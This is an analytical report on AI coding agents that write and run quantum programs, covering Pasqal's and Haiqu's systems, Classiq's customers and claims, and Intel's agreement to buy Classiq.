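In August 2026, 财联社's *AI智能体能自主生成并运行量子计算代码* relayed a Nature report about an agent from Pasqal, a French company whose quantum computers use neutral atoms as qubits. The agent takes instructions in English, writes a program and runs it on a real machine. The news comes from the paper by Dalyac and colleagues, three of whom work at Pasqal. The fourth, Christophe Jurczak, co-founded the company, according to Geekweek's *Rewolucja w kodowaniu. Agent AI programuje komputery kwantowe*.

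The agent is Claude Code with six skills. It reads a research paper, patent or request and writes a specification of the experiment, which the researcher can inspect and change. It turns the specification into code for Pulser, Pasqal's Python library. These programs specify where to place the atoms and how a laser's strength and frequency should change over time, instead of using gates. Before using the quantum machine, the agent simulates the experiment twice, once without noise and once with the machine's current noise levels, to see whether the effect is likely to survive the noise.

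Dalyac and colleagues tried the agent on three problems. The first was to reproduce a 2019 experiment in which a laser excites atoms in a repeating pattern. They deliberately asked for every third atom to be excited, which the machine couldn't do. The agent worked out that the laser sequence would take too long, but that a pattern with every second atom excited would fit. It had jobs running in less than an hour, after three prompts. The results from 56 atoms in Canada and 96 atoms in Saudi Arabia matched the 2019 data within statistical error. The researchers, not the agent, thought of arranging the atoms in a ring and using the second machine.

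The second problem, which came from a theory paper that predicted patterns on a triangular grid, took 43 exchanges. The agent chose to measure the average magnetization, which depends only on how many atoms are excited, so it can't distinguish the predicted pattern from any other arrangement with the same number of excited atoms. The program ran smoothly and the data looked plausible, so only someone who knew the physics could see that the agent had chosen the wrong measurement.

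For the third problem, the agent implemented a method from a Pasqal patent for colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. On graphs with 20 points, the method needed no more colours than a standard method on an ordinary computer. With 80 points, it needed 1.44 more on average. At one stage many results seemed to break the colouring rule because the software listed the atoms in one order and the measurements in another. The agent wrongly attributed this to the behaviour of the atoms, and an expert found the error by checking the raw data.

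This is the strongest published evidence that an agent can take a request all the way to a quantum computer and get a correct result. It is also good evidence that experts still have to check the work. Qmod might have made the ordering error less likely, because it returns results by variable name, but no compiler would have detected that the agent was measuring the wrong quantity.

Dalyac and colleagues had a second agent read theory papers about similar arrays of atoms. Of the 526 it could classify, it judged 258 feasible on Pasqal's current machines. These are rough estimates, and most of the experiments have not been tried.

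### Haiqu's AgenticOS

Haiqu, which makes software to run quantum programs more efficiently, launched its "Agentic Quantum Operating System" on 6 May (Quantum Computing Report, *Haiqu Launches Agentic Quantum Operating System to Accelerate Enterprise R&D*, 2026), 13 days after Classiq's announcement. Like Classiq, Haiqu claimed novelty, calling its product the "first full-stack quantum intelligence platform".

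Haiqu said its software had cut the cost of one molecular simulation from $30,000 to about $25, and the time from more than nine hours to about 30 seconds. The company credited these savings to more efficient execution, so they don't show how well the agents perform. Haiqu also claimed that its software could run up to 100 times more operations than rival approaches on current machines, but IT Brief UK noted that the announcement gave no details of the comparison.

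By October the product was called AgenticOS. *Can teams of AI agents make quantum research more reliable?* (Sandle, 2026) describes it as a set of specialized agents that leaves researchers in control of assumptions and checks. Dulal, Grandadam and two colleagues, all at Haiqu, give the details in *Demonstration of a Structured Agentic Workflow for Applied Quantum Computing Research* (2026).

Their system divides a project into stages. The first agents turn a loose request into a precise problem, search the literature and propose a plan. A researcher approves the plan before any coding starts. Other agents then turn the plan into tests, which the agents writing the code can't change. Each stage passes on a written record instead of its whole conversation. The aim is to avoid programs that run well but solve the wrong problem.

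Dulal and colleagues demonstrated this by calculating the energy barrier that a proton must cross to move between two water molecules. In their simplified model, the exact answer is 574 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt). The system's program for a 30-qubit quantum method gave 555 meV. The error of 19 meV is less than half the limit for chemical accuracy that Ho and Li used. The best of the ordinary approximate methods gave 606 meV, and the worst gave 83 meV. However, the quantum method ran on a noiseless simulator. The workflow had a stage for hardware experiments, but the researchers didn't run it.

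Haiqu also gave the problem to Claude Code five times, with the same language model but without the stages. The five runs used different arrangements of the atoms, and three left some electrons out of the calculation although the prompt called for all of them. Haiqu presents these as silent failures, but the prompt was confusing because it first called for a workflow with a reduced set of electrons and later included an instruction to skip that step. It also didn't specify that the proton had to move in a straight line, and the proton's path varied between runs. With Haiqu's system, a researcher had settled such questions in advance. The comparison is therefore better evidence for defining the problem before coding than for Haiqu's software, and a Classiq customer could also define the problem first.

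### The systems side by side

The published evaluations measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Running a program on a quantum computer no longer sets Classiq's agent apart, since four of the other systems can do it or have reportedly done it. Classiq's agent differs most clearly in its use of Qmod and the Qmod compiler.

| System | Input | Writes | Quantum hardware | Published evaluation | Access |
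|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classiq agent | Requests, papers, diagrams, code | Qmod | Yes | None with figures | Subscription; plugin for enterprise customers only |
| QAgent | Requests | OpenQASM | Simulated in tests | 12 circuits and 15 combinations | Open source |
| Qiskit Code Assistant | Requests, unfinished code | Qiskit | Not by itself | Includes three circuits tested by Fu and colleagues | Premium Plan for use through MCP |
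| Coding agent with IBM's MCP servers | Requests | Qiskit | Yes | None in IBM's documentation | Mostly open source; IBM account for hardware |
| qBraid's Agent Mode | Requests | Python, with Qiskit, Cirq, PennyLane and others | Yes, with approval | None in qBraid's documentation | qBraid account; uses paid credits |
| Pasqal's agent | Requests, papers, patents | Pulser | Yes | Three case studies by Dalyac and colleagues | Machines open to outside cloud users |
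| Haiqu's AgenticOS | Research questions, papers | Code that can use Haiqu's toolkit | Yes, according to Haiqu | One simulated case study by Dulal and colleagues | Early access for some companies at launch |

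## Applications, commercial value and the sale to Intel

In April, Classiq named five fields for its agent: pharmaceuticals, finance, aerospace, the car industry and quantum error correction. Customers have used Classiq's platform in at least two of these fields, but the published accounts describe the purpose of the work in more detail than its results.

### What customers have built

The clearest examples come from finance and the car industry. According to Globes' *Intel buys Israeli quantum computing co Classiq for $2.2b* (2026), the bank HSBC developed an application to detect fraud. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo launched one to price options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. BMW simulated how cars behave with parts made of different materials, to reduce the need for physical tests.

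Globes describes these uses without giving a problem size, a machine or a measured result. The subject of BMW's work is also unclear. Globes calls it vehicle dynamics (how a car moves), while Wheatley (2026), in *Intel buys quantum software pioneer Classiq for $2.2B*, calls it aerodynamics (how air flows around the car).

There is less evidence from the other fields. In Ynet's *אחרי אקזיט המיליארדים, מייסד קלאסיק הישראלית מדבר* (2026), Minerbi listed the airline Lufthansa and Ichilov, a hospital in Tel Aviv, among Classiq's users, but that doesn't show what either achieved. The closest example to pharmaceuticals is probably Siegelwax's benzene simulation, which ran on an ordinary computer.

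One of Classiq's two better-publicized joint projects was with Comcast, an American internet provider, and the chipmaker AMD. On 17 February 2026, Classiq announced that it had worked with them to demonstrate a quantum algorithm for "more resilient and reliable" internet delivery, according to its *Press Releases*. AMD is best known for processors for ordinary computers, so it probably simulated the circuit or ran the conventional part of a hybrid calculation.

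In November 2025, Classiq announced a "quantum-classical breakthrough" with Nvidia in digital twins and computational fluid dynamics. A digital twin is a detailed computer model of a real object, and computational fluid dynamics is the use of computers to calculate how air or liquid flows, for example through a jet engine. Classiq's headline mentions Nvidia but not BMW, so this work may be separate from BMW's simulation.

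There is no good evidence that either project beat classical methods. In its headlines, Classiq calls one a demonstration and the other a breakthrough, but doesn't claim that either gave a better or cheaper answer than ordinary software would. A project that ran only on a simulator couldn't have shown a quantum speed-up, because a simulator runs on an ordinary computer. A fair test on a real quantum computer would also run the best conventional method on the same problem and compare answer quality, total time and cost.

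No published customer case credits the agent either. Both joint projects came before the April announcement, and Globes credits Classiq's platform for the work at BMW and the banks. Classiq already had AI tools in 2025, so AI may have written some of the code, but this is a guess.

When The Jerusalem Post asked Minerbi about AI in October, he said that Classiq had used many "quantum AI agents" and that various industries operate them (*Intel agrees to buy Classiq in biggest Israeli acquisition since Mobileye*). He cited no company, problem or result in the published answer. The best-documented programs from the agent are still the small examples in Classiq's guides, such as the search through 16 pairs of numbers.

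### "Production-ready" without commercial value

Classiq promises "Production-Ready Portable Quantum Applications" in a heading of its April press release. In ordinary software, "production" means real use by a business or its customers rather than testing.

Six months later, at a briefing the day after Intel announced that it would buy Classiq, Minerbi told journalists in Hebrew that quantum computing "brings no applicable commercial value to anyone today" (בליזובסקי, 2026, *20 שנה מבטיחים מיליוני קיוביטים*). בליזובסקי had asked why machines with millions of qubits still didn't exist after about 20 years of promises.

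The two statements can both be true if "production-ready" means only that the code is well made and can run on real machines. But most businesses would take it to mean that the application is ready to do useful work, and by Minerbi's own account no quantum application yet makes money. Minerbi's remark also conflicts with Globes's report that Intesa's application allows more profit per transaction. Minerbi's version is more credible, because a chief executive would have good reason to mention a customer who was making money from the product.

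Minerbi said Classiq built the software because, when the company started in 2020, large companies were building extremely powerful computers that nobody could work with. The machines had no operating system or development tools, a problem he called "almost embarrassing" in the Ynet interview. He admitted that developing "an operating system for a computer that doesn't exist yet" was a gamble. Two or three years later, the machines had improved, an industry had formed, and Classiq already had a product to sell to it.

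Minerbi also argues that the main challenge has shifted from science to engineering, where progress is visible from one quarter to the next. He conceded to Blizovsky that hardware companies hadn't kept all the promises they made between 2021 and 2026. He expects that for at least the next 15 years, quantum processors will work alongside ordinary and graphics processors in data centres, each doing part of a calculation.

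These are good reasons for a software company to start early, since a compiler takes years to develop, but they are weaker reasons for a customer. IBM (2026) projects that its Blue Jay computer will be able to run 1 billion operations in the mid-2030s, more than 100,000 times the 7,500 gates for which IBM reports accurate results today. A customer that needs a machine like that could be writing its program almost a decade before it can run.

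Classiq's compiler will also change over such a long time, and it may start to reject programs it accepts today, just as it began rejecting some previously accepted programs in December 2025.

If the agent can turn a request into a good program in minutes, a company has more reason to wait for a useful quantum computer before requesting one. Better reasons to experiment now are to learn which of the company's problems suit a quantum computer and to find or train staff who can tell when the agent's program doesn't solve the intended problem, since both take longer than getting a program.

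Classiq can earn money from quantum computing before its customers do, because some organizations are already paying to prepare for it. In July, Classiq (2026) announced a commercial agreement with QAI, a South Korean data-centre company, to offer its platform to businesses, public institutions and researchers there.

### Intel's agreement to buy Classiq

On 26 October 2026, Intel published a press release titled "Intel to Acquire Classiq to Create a Full-stack Quantum Computing Platform". Full-stack means that one company supplies both the hardware and the software. Intel expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

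Intel didn't disclose the price. Bloomberg reported about $2.3 billion and Globes $2.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Agrees to Acquire Classiq to Expand Its Quantum Computing Business* (2026). The two figures are probably compatible, because Globes subtracts the roughly $100 million in cash that it estimates Classiq still has.

Classiq had raised just over $200 million since 2020. Its Series C, the latest main funding round, raised $135 million and valued the company at $600 million, according to The Jerusalem Post. Intel is reportedly paying nearly four times that valuation. SoftBank joined the round in July 2025, and IonQ, AMD and Qualcomm's investment arm invested that November. Minerbi told Globes that before the talks with Intel, Classiq had considered listing its shares in New York or merging with a listed company.

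Intel makes silicon spin qubits, which store information in an electron's spin. It has worked on quantum computing since 2015 and says it can make the chips at scale with the equipment it uses for ordinary ones. It lacked comparable software. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in the announcement that the deal would turn the company's quantum group into "a full-stack quantum computing business". Liang (2026) reports in *Intel CEO sees quantum computing as third pillar* that Tan wants quantum computing to stand beside Intel's ordinary and graphics processors.

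Intel had already described a long-term plan for a full-stack commercial quantum computer in 2023, when it released its 12-qubit research chip, Tunnel Falls.

Intel compares Classiq's software to electronic design automation, according to Evertiq's *Intel to acquire quantum software company Classiq* (2026). Classiq's engineers made the same comparison in 2024. The comparison fits the synthesis engine better than the agent.

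The agent seems to have had only a small part in Intel's case for the deal. According to 鲍's *英特尔宣布收购以色列独角兽Classiq，CEO陈立武：将打造全栈量子计算业务*, Intel listed AI tools as one component of Classiq's platform, next to its modelling language and design automation. Intel also warned investors that the timetable for commercial quantum computing and the size of the market remain uncertain. Such warnings are routine, but this one is consistent with what Minerbi told journalists the next day.

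Tan had invested in Classiq years before the deal. Fierce Electronics' *Classiq raises $33 million, plus quantum updates from IonQ, Rigetti and more* names him as an individual investor in the company's 2022 funding round. He was then executive chairman of Cadence, a leading maker of chip-design software, so he would have understood the comparison with chip design from experience. Wheatley reports that Tan also took part in the Series C in May 2025, two months after becoming Intel's chief executive.

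Globes calls Tan the driving force behind the purchase. If Tan still holds shares in Classiq, this creates a conflict of interest, because a higher price would benefit Tan personally at the expense of Intel's shareholders. The usual safeguard is for directors with no stake in the seller to approve the terms.

### Where the deal ranks

Classiq is at best Intel's fourth-largest acquisition, after the chipmaker Altera ($16.7 billion in 2015), the driver-assistance company Mobileye ($15.3 billion in 2017) and the security company McAfee (about $7.7 billion in 2011). Press reports disagree on the ranking, and Wheatley wrongly calls the deal Intel's second-largest, after Mobileye. The ranking excludes Intel's April 2026 agreement to buy back a 49% stake in its Irish factory venture for $14.2 billion (Intel, 2026), because that wasn't the purchase of a company.

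Globes makes the narrower claim that the deal is Intel's second-largest acquisition in Israel. This appears to be right, but only by a small margin, because Intel paid $2 billion for the Israeli chip company Habana Labs.

Globes also calls the Classiq deal the biggest acquisition of a quantum computing company, which is plausible. The quantum computer maker IonQ agreed to buy SkyWater in a deal worth about $1.8 billion, according to IT Digest's *IonQ to Acquire SkyWater Technology*, but SkyWater manufactures chips for many purposes. IBM had announced in July that it was acquiring HRL, partly for its knowledge of silicon spin qubits, so Globes goes too far in describing the Classiq deal as the first purchase of quantum technology by a big technology company.

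### What Intel's ownership could mean for rival hardware

Intel says that after the purchase it will keep supporting Classiq's existing integrations with other companies' quantum computers. For now it has a strong commercial reason to do so, because limiting the software to Intel's own chips would remove most of what customers are paying for. Intel's 2023 research chip, Tunnel Falls, has only 12 qubits, too few for Classiq's 16-qubit circuit for x² + 1, while IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 120.

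Intel is also investing in other approaches. Its venture capital arm led a €152 million funding round for QuantWare, a Dutch maker of quantum processors, according to Bloomberg's *Intel's VC Arm Backs Dutch Chipmaker for Quantum Computers* (2026).

The promise covers only existing integrations, so Intel could keep it and still add a rival's next machine late or give its own chips the best optimization. The synthesis engine also needs details of each machine, and IBM and IonQ may hesitate to share details of unreleased chips with a competitor's subsidiary, even if Intel treats them fairly.

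An early sign might be Classiq's work with C12, a French company that also builds spin-qubit processors. OurCrowd (2026) reported that the two companies announced a partnership in January. C12 now competes with Intel, Classiq's future owner, for the same kind of customer.

Globes compares the deal to Google's purchase of Android, which gave Google influence over phones made by other companies. Intel would have much less influence over quantum computers. Phone makers needed an operating system, but IBM already has Qiskit and Pasqal has Pulser, so both can sell computers without Classiq. Customers with programs written in Qmod depend most on Classiq.

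For Classiq's customers, neglect by Intel may be a bigger risk than favouritism. According to Globes, most of Intel's acquisitions in Israel have failed, and Intel shut down one of the companies, Granulate, after paying $650 million for it. But Intel plans to make Classiq its global development centre for quantum computing. "Intel isn't making a move like this to keep us small and cute", Minerbi told Ynet. If Intel did lose interest, customers couldn't maintain the compiler themselves and would eventually have to rewrite their programs in another language.
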